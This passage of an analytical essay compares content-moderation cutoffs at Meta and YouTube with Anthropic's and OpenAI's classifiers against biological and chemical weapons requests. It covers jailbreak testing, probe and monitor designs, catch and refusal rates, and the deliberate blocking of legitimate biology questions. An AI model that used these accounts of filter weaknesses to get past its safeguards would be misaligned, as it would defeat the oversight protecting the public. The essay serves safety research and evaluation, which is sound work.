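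The lower cutoff may not have caused this removal. The video scored high enough for an automatic rejection, so it might have been removed under the old cutoff too, and the Oversight Board wrote only that the change "may have" made the problem worse. The appeal was the clearer failure, because an appeal that goes back to the same kind of classifier will usually repeat the original mistake.

The main problem in the hostage case was an outdated rule rather than a cutoff, so a more accurate classifier would not have kept the post up. Meta removed a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life because its rules banned footage of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, and it had stored a copy in a bank that automatically catches identical videos. Families were soon sharing this footage to call for the hostages' release. Meta began to allow it around 20 October, but only from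 accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, and it did not extend the exception to everyone until 16 November.

Nobody has published an overall rate of wrong removals for those weeks. Meta told Warren that it removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but did not give separate figures for each language. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of suppressed content from over 60 countries and said the cases were not necessarily representative. The Intercept saw hidden comments that consisted only of emojis, including one of three Palestinian flags. Meta replied that it hid the flag only in offensive contexts that broke its rules. These cases are good evidence that Meta suppressed legitimate posts, but they do not show how many more it suppressed because of the lower cutoffs.

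Meta softened the effect of its errors by withholding the "strikes" that normally follow a removal by the matching system. Strikes are penalties that can add up to a suspended account. The Board thought this helped but was not enough, since the posts were still gone. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but pointed out that the situation had changed by November, because terrorists were no longer using social media to broadcast their atrocities and people in Gaza were trying to document harm to civilians.

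Meta had still not restored its old cutoffs on 11 December. In spring 2024 it told campaigners that it had lifted "most" of its temporary measures. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, objected in its *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024) that there was no clear evidence of this. Meta had also set no public end date, so outsiders could not tell when the emergency cutoffs had become the normal ones.

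### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's classifiers normally flag videos for human reviewers, who decide whether to remove them. Each quarter the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule. When the Covid-19 pandemic kept reviewers at home in 2020, the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle or let the classifiers remove videos on their own. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to over-enforce, knowing it would remove some harmless videos. For violent extremism and child safety it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

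The table combines YouTube's account with figures from The Verge Today and MyJoyOnline.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | more than 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | more than 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | more than 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | about 1.5% |

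Removals rose by a factor of about 1.8 (YouTube wrote "more than double" in its own post) and reinstatements by a factor of almost four. Errors therefore seem to have grown faster than removals, as one would expect when a company acts on a classifier's flags without a second check. The comparison is a little rough because YouTube had put extra staff on appeals and reinstated some videos whose owners had appealed in an earlier quarter.

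The 1.5% is a minimum because it counts only mistakes that uploaders appealed. They appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and YouTube found that half of those appeals, 160,000 in all, were justified. The true number of wrongful removals could be several times higher, and the appeals data wouldn't show it. It is surely lower than the roughly 5.5 million that would result if YouTube had been wrong equally often about the videos nobody appealed, because people who upload spam know that it is spam and rarely appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) lists 3.2 million spam videos among the removals.

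Appeals undercount wrong removals. Some people never notice that their post was removed, or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. According to Axios, 42% of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views. Others try to appeal but can't. Human Rights Watch documented over 300 cases in 2023 in which users could not appeal a restriction on their Instagram or Facebook account, for example because the button did not work. A platform can also reject a valid appeal. The Al-Shifa video would have been counted as a correct removal if the Oversight Board had not chosen to review it.

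The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor substitute for an error rate. It can rise because the classifier got worse, because the company began granting appeals more readily, or because fewer users who had broken the rules appealed.

YouTube limited the harm from wrong removals much as Meta later did. It issued no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Its account of the change shows that wrong removals rose, but doesn't estimate how many harmful videos people watched before and after, so readers can't tell how much viewers benefited.

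### Estimating what the filters miss

When a platform fails to remove a post that breaks its rules, no appeal follows, so the platform has to search for such posts itself. Meta's main measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company takes a sample of content that people saw and has it labelled to estimate how much breaks the rules.

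Meta also publishes the share of removed content that it found before anyone reported it. For hate speech, this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). The figure doesn't measure how much of all hate speech Meta catches, because it excludes the posts Meta missed. A system that finds and removes 97 posts itself and 3 after user reports scores 97% whether it missed ten other posts or ten thousand. Meta makes the same point and calls prevalence its most important metric.

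Measuring prevalence requires labelling many views because violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about seven violating ones. To reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, a platform would have to label more than a million views before the rise and as many again afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper method. It oversamples content that many people see or that a classifier considers risky, then corrects for this in the estimate. An item that was 100 times as likely to enter the sample counts for one hundredth as much. A language model labels the sample, and its labels are checked against a set of items with known answers.

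Small labelling errors can greatly distort prevalence estimates at these levels. If true prevalence is 0.07% and the labeller wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless views as a violation, the estimate will be about 0.17%, more than twice the true figure. Retraining reviewers can therefore make a platform's measured prevalence jump even though nothing has changed for users.

Prevalence also differs from a miss rate. If people post twice as much violent material and the filter catches the same share, prevalence roughly doubles while the miss rate stays the same. Prevalence counts views, so a missed post seen by a million people weighs a million times as much as one seen by a single person. This weighting is reasonable for gore or insults, where the harm grows with the audience.

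Meta now has a better measure of wrong removals than appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content it has acted on, has people label it again, and calculates the share that broke the rules. The sample includes removals that nobody appealed. However, the labellers apply Meta's rules, so a post removed under a bad rule still counts as correct. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that the accounting firm EY assessed Meta's figures for late 2021, including prevalence and appeals, and found them fairly stated. EY, too, used criteria that Meta had specified.

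### Meta in January 2025

By late 2024 Meta had decided that it was removing too much content. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", as quoted by The Post Millennial. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before taking content down. The filters would also focus on illegal and high-severity violations instead of scanning for every kind, and Meta would act on less severe violations only after somebody reported them. Zuckerberg gave free expression as the reason and acknowledged that the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

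Meta removed nearly 2.4 billion pieces of content in the last quarter of 2024 and about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. Over the same period, Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half. By summer the reduction in mistakes was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

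As Social Media Today pointed out, some of that drop would have happened even if the filters had become no more accurate, because a platform that removes less also makes fewer wrong removals. If American removals fell by a third, as they did worldwide, while mistakes halved, the share of removals that were wrong would have fallen by only a quarter. Meta published no precision figure from before the change, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much that share actually changed.

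Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This percentage is much lower because it is a share of all posts rather than of removals, but users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. By mid-2026 precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

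Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. If that is accurate, much of what it stopped removing was either harmless or seen by few people, and the tradeoff Zuckerberg accepted worked out fairly well. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

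| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | rose further | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed the labels |
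| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The early 2025 figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and the late 2025 figures from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The reported share of views that show violent content has tripled, but Meta attributes most of the summer jump to labelling. The later figures may not be comparable either, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. The spring 2025 entry is the most informative because in it Meta attributes a rise in harmful content to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta then added measures to limit the rise. When prevalence fell in late 2025, Meta credited adjustments to its detection technology but did not specify whether it had improved the classifier or only made it stricter.

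Critics argue that the figures make the change look better than it was. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of presenting the first results as a victory. Violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, an increase of roughly 40%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that Meta loosened some of its rules in the same month, and that prevalence counts only what breaks the current rules. A post that violated the rules in 2024 may be allowed in 2025, so prevalence can stay flat while people see more of what the old rules banned. To separate the effect of the looser rules from that of the new removal threshold, Meta would have to label a sample of recent posts under the 2024 rules.

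Before any results were available, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement. Total removals fell by only about a third in the first quarter, but that total includes areas where Meta kept scanning for all violations, so enforcement against hate speech may have fallen by more.

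An average over all views can also hide a large change for a small group. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, counted antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress. It found an average of 6.5 a day before the change and 29.9 a day after early February 2025, according to an opinion article, JNS's *The data makes it undeniable*. Those pages are not a random sample, and the count alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to Meta's policy. But an increase of this size would hardly show up in prevalence for the whole of Facebook. BSR had recommended that Meta track prevalence by the group under attack. In a December 2025 update, Meta (2025) declined to take this further, citing limited resources. (It did adopt another of BSR's suggestions, a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers who are likely to understand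 the dialect.)

High-profile mistakes have continued. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions that autumn on the No Kings protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. According to *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (IANS, 2026), the Board argued that Meta's safeguards should have detected the No Kings error and asked why the accounts were not on the list for extra human review. A precision figure of 91% counts every wrongful removal equally, whether of a campaign account or a holiday photo.

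Meta is moving more of its moderation work to AI. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and that the newer systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English. Meta responded that in its own tests the newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Both claims could be true, and fewer mistakes per decision may not mean fewer mistakes in total. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but about 15% more decisions than people did, the number of mistakes stays about the same.

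### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer that moves a cutoff faces the same tradeoff as Meta and can copy some of Meta's methods. It can have people relabel a sample of blocked requests and then publish the classifier's precision, rather than wait for complaints. It can suspend account penalties while a stricter cutoff is in force, and set a date for reviewing an emergency setting. It should also expect the same cutoff to work differently in different languages. If it offers appeals, something other than the original classifier has to decide them.

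When a platform removes a post by mistake, it can restore the post, as Meta did with the Al-Shifa video, although by then the news may be old. When an AI model wrongly refuses a question, however, there is no post to restore. The user may reword the question or ask a competitor's model, and the developer may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. Appeals would therefore probably undercount wrong refusals even more than they undercount wrong removals.

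Misses differ even more between social networks and AI models. A harmful post is public, so other users can report it and the platform can take it down before many people have seen it. Meta's policy of waiting for reports depends on this. An AI model's answer is private, so if the model explains how to make a weapon, only the person who asked knows, and that person has no reason to report it. The developer can ban the account later, but it cannot recall the answer. For dangerous requests, the filter has to work before the answer goes out, which is a reason to accept more wrong blocks than a social network would.

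Prevalence is also a poor guide to this kind of harm. Usually only one person sees an answer, so its danger has little to do with views. Misses may be too rare to find by sampling. The example filter in the first section let through 5 harmful requests a day among the almost 10 million it allowed, so a random sample of a million allowed requests would contain, on average, half a miss. Oversampling requests that a classifier scores as suspicious would help, but it would not help find attacks that the classifier scores as harmless, which are the most likely to get through. A developer has to attack its own filter or investigate suspicious accounts to find those.

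## Weapons filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that it thought might help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and each added filters that act before an answer reaches the user. Anthropic set its cutoff mostly by deciding how many refusals it could accept, then catching as much harmful content as it could within that limit. OpenAI set a minimum share of biology content that had to go through a closer check, and accepted that the check would block some harmless requests. Neither company derived its cutoff from an amount of harm it would tolerate.

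### The ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorts protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 applies once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then show that its measures make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. The company activated the Level 3 deployment standard in May 2025.

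The policy doesn't define "robust" with a number. It lists seven things Anthropic must do, including mapping the likely threats, building several layers of defence and fixing jailbreaks promptly. It mentions a high catch rate only as an example of layered defence and doesn't specify the rate. Anthropic must also show by red-teaming that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help. A footnote leaves the pass mark open because it depends partly on how quickly the company can notice and fix a jailbreak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. The policy leaves the cutoff, the catch rate and the refusal rate to the team.

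Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of that argument. Because nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons, Anthropic explains, it adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of its own standard, which required it to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged stricter possible readings, such as guarding against unlikely paths too, but considered them disproportionately burdensome. The wide ranges in the earlier risk models confirm that solid statistics are lacking, but their absence also means that Anthropic found itself in compliance with a standard it had written and interpreted itself.

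Anthropic expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Someone who needed a new jailbreak for every question would probably give up, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It excluded threats that need only a short conversation from its main analysis and acknowledges that its protection against them is weaker.

Besides the classifiers that block answers, Anthropic uses slower, more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks after the fact. Vetted users can get an exemption from the blocking. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. It can often adjust the classifiers to stop a new attack within 1 to 10 days.

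The closest thing to a numerical tolerance in the safeguards report is Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". At that rate, someone who worked on a weapon for two months would have between 6 and 12 days on which a working jailbreak was public. They could save their questions for those days, although Anthropic expected them to need advice throughout the work and jailbroken answers to be somewhat worse. Anthropic thought it would notice if such jailbreaks were far more common, and would then consider more burdensome fixes.

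### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds the filter. The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. The chemical weapons version allows topics such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

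A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translates and paraphrases this material, rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate more attacks. The team also adds ordinary questions and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers train on plenty of harmless text.

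Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. One scores the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier updates its estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the cutoff, the system stops the answer, but it cannot take back text the user has already seen.

The cutoff works only if the rest of the system enforces it. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired, and for a while one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

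### A limit on refusals

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, which was too much for a practical product. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first when they designed it and set its cutoffs, and 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of trying.

The team then added more harmless categories to the constitution, varied the training data further and recalibrated the cutoffs. With the original CBRN rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic emphasises a figure of 0.38%, which comes from a version whose rules covered only chemical weapons, so part of the drop from 44% is probably due to the narrower task.

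The 0.38% is also an increase over the model's own refusal rate, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues add that it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

To choose the cutoffs, they tried many combinations for the two classifiers. They kept the one that blocked the most jailbreaks in a test set while staying within three limits:

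- at most 0.5% more wrong refusals than the unfiltered model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% wrong refusals on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5% more wrong refusals on OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal

Anthropic capped wrong blocks, whereas the hypothetical developer in the earlier Neyman-Pearson example capped misses and accepted the wrong blocks that resulted. Anthropic's catch rate was just over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. If it had been 80%, this procedure would not have required the team to lower the cutoff. Someone would have had to decide separately that 80% was too low, and then either build a better classifier or accept more refusals.

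The need to limit computation also constrained the filter. The improved version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same refusal limit, but they built this version on Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to save computing power. A team with less computing power would have to accept more missed attacks, more refusals or both.

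In a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's filter that covered chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged that one entry was a universal jailbreak. For the filter it deployed under ASL-3, Anthropic used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer wrong refusals than the tested version produced. It warned that the deployed filter might be less robust as a result.

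In tests before release, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of past attacks, up from 93.1% for an older system. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public tests of hazardous biology knowledge, but Anthropic had not expected them to block every question, because the tests' makers left out the most dangerous ones.

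Biologists bear much of the burden of this protection, while most users would hardly notice this type of filter. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on newly discovered attacks and cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But wrong refusals on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

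By January 2026 Anthropic had a replacement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra refusals and computation had limited the older system's use. Attackers had also learned to make the question or the answer look harmless by itself. The team therefore built a classifier that reads the two together. It caught more attacks but used 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers.

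The team put a check that needs much less computation in front of it. The check is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while writing, into a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run on all traffic. A long answer creates many chances for a false alarm, so the system averages the score over neighbouring tokens instead of reacting to a single spike.

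If the probe's score exceeds its own cutoff, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

In a month-long shadow deployment, the filter ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At the earlier example's 10 million requests a day, the probe would flag about 550,000 and the system would block 5,000. Refusing everything the probe flagged would block about 110 times as many requests.

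The two cutoffs also have different purposes. In an earlier version with a small classifier in place of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's cutoff to flag the vast majority of attacks from past red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger classifier. They set the stronger classifier's cutoff so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat. When they tested the probe combined with a classifier, they again calibrated the cutoff to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The first check is strict because its mistakes only use extra computing power, while a limit on refusals sets the second cutoff, which determines whether users are refused.

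The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
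| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1%. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. If each conversation had five queries and the blocks fell at random, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.25% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that, but slightly more than the two designs in between.

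The averages again hide who gets blocked. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, 0.05% of all queries would be 5% of those. (The biology filter that Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 in 2026 covers a wider range of questions, so these figures do not apply to it.)

In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious jailbreak in the final system and no universal one. This is the best result in the table, but one discovery is weak evidence. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

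### OpenAI's "High" category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level below the "Critical" level that Astra reached in cybersecurity. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a model released that July that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much, but treated it as High to be cautious.

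The framework then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI took this to mean that users should be unable to cause severe harm by the routes it had studied, and that if a harmful answer did get out, the company should detect and respond to the misuse before it led to severe harm. After reading a confidential report, the internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. As at Anthropic, the standard specifies the result that the team must argue for and who reviews the argument, but not how many harmful answers may get through.

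OpenAI filled much of this gap with written categories:

- Weaponization is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that meaningfully improves someone's ability to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent.
- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work.

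OpenAI blocks the first two categories. Since the high-risk category can include vaccine research, the company turns away some legitimate scientists on purpose.

### What the biology monitors catch

The card for ChatGPT agent includes test results for both of OpenAI's checks, the fast topic classifier and the slower monitor that reasons about the answer.

| Check | What it should flag | Catch rate | Precision |
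|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's cutoff so that the classifier would recognise at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. About a quarter of what it flags has nothing to do with biology, but this does little harm because a flag only sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor. Misses are more serious because those conversations never reach the monitor. If the classifier misses harmful biology as often as other biology, the whole system can catch at most 96% of the harmful content.

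Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm rather than for a topic, so it can leave an ordinary question about photosynthesis unflagged. OpenAI's topic classifier should send the same question to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI's approach needs more computing power when people ask many biology questions, but it can closely check a harmful question even if the question doesn't look suspicious.

The reasoning monitor has no published cutoff. It assigns each answer to a category, so in practice the refusal threshold is the wording that separates high-risk from low-risk biology. OpenAI could refuse more or less by changing that wording, just as Anthropic refused less after adding harmless topics to its constitution.

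OpenAI tested this monitor on deliberately hard cases, including borderline questions and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so its catch rate on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher than 83.8%. Its precision in real traffic could be higher than in the test, because the harmless test cases were unusually difficult, or lower, because harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic. The experts who labelled the cases applied OpenAI's categories, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus can count as a correct flag, much as a removal under a bad rule counts as correct in Meta's precision figure.

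OpenAI writes that it favoured a high catch rate over precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses. The company's expert testers reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology. The card gives no refusal rate for real traffic, so readers cannot tell how common such cases are. Anthropic published that rate for its 2026 filter, but no catch rate on OpenAI's test cases is available for that filter, so outsiders cannot tell which company's filter is stricter.

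The monitors back up the model's own training. On two sets of hard prompts, training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% and 96.9% of the time. If the monitor caught 83.8% of the remaining unsafe answers, unsafe answers would still get through on about 2% of the prompts in the harder set. The real share could be much higher, because a disguised request that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor. OpenAI has since developed this training into a method for giving safe partial answers, which the *GPT-5 System Card* calls safe-completions.

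*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the newest of these documents, describes a similar pair of checks. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has also added classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. When a classifier is triggered, the system pauses the answer while another check decides whether the content is harmful.

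Based on SecureBio's test results, about 95% of Astra's refusals would be correct if half of all biology questions were harmful, but fewer than 2% would be correct if 1 in 1,000 were harmful.

### Account review and bans

OpenAI counts its account reviews and bans as part of the same safeguard. For ChatGPT agent, the human reviewers include biological threat experts. The company also tries to stop banned users from returning with new accounts and may contact the police in extreme cases.

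This makes the monitor's misses less worrying if the attacker needs many answers. If the monitor had an independent 83.8% chance of catching each harmful request, someone who made three would go undetected about 0.4% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because whatever hides one request probably hides the next. A ban also comes too late if the first answer was enough, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, is relying on attacks taking weeks or months.

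OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from its red team. Every tester active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned all of them. This is a good sign, but people paid to attack a model for two days are easier to spot than someone who asks one careful question a week. The test also didn't measure how many innocent researchers the process would flag, and wrongly banning a researcher does much more harm than refusing one question.

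OpenAI does not publish the risk thresholds that trigger a deeper review of an Astra user's account. It says the thresholds vary between products and will change.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds the model's training and monitor moderately robust but warns that sophisticated users may do better against them than the tests suggest. It also objects that OpenAI does not explain which results from its capability tests would concern it. The same objection applies to the monitor, since OpenAI reported a catch rate of 83.8% without saying what rate would have been too low for release.

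### Should a refusal limit depend on the danger?

Anthropic's refusal limit is practical because a team can measure refusals in an afternoon, whereas it mostly has to guess the number of attackers and their chances of success. The limit also stops a cautious team from building another filter like the prototype with a 44% refusal rate, which was too high to deploy. When the classifier improves, the team can catch more attacks without inconveniencing more users.

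The weakness of this limit is that it doesn't depend on how much damage the model could do. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the filter to the same 0.1% of WildChat for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. That was reasonable in an experiment comparing filters, since it held refusals constant. But under the same rule in deployment, a model twice as dangerous would get no stricter a cutoff. OpenAI's 95% minimum for recognising biology has the same problem.

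Both companies deal with this by testing the finished system and asking senior people whether it is safe enough. That can work, and the tests did lead Anthropic to redesign its filter. But without a pass mark, the same result could be accepted for one model and for a much more dangerous one. Anthropic could keep its refusal limit and add a minimum number of hours it should take skilled testers to find a universal jailbreak, with a higher minimum for more capable models. The company already collects the data it would need to set this minimum. In the 2025 public test, the four participants who got answers to all eight questions each needed at least an estimated 33 hours.

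## Claude Fable 5 and biology questions

Anthropic's refusal threshold for its 2025 filters did not depend on how dangerous the model was. But in June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 riskier in biology than any model it had released before, so it blocked nearly every biology question, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. Two months later, it let most of the harmless ones through again.

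### Acceptable risk in version 3 of the policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 dropped the company's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

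The company promises to publish a Risk Report on its own models every three to six months, assessing the risk that remains after safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. The judgement about whether benefits justify the remaining risk is a risk tolerance in ISO's sense, because it concerns the harm left after treatment. But it has no fixed ceiling, since a larger benefit could justify a larger risk.

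The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. Like the trigger for the ASL-3 standard, it is about significant help to people with a basic technical background, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that now holds such projects back. With the model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

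At CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters from 2025. This fixed baseline is more definite than an adjective alone, but the policy does not specify how to measure robustness, and the baseline does not rise as models become more capable. At CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. In practice, the filter covers more topics but does not necessarily catch a higher share of harmful requests within each.

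### The verdict on CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch covers both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic's specialists wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

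The strongest evidence in favour of CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without one beat them all on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

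Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for a leading specialist on at least some tasks. The evidence is limited because there were only six teams. All six used the model, so the exercise could not compare generalists using the model with specialists working without it. That comparison would be more relevant to CB-2.

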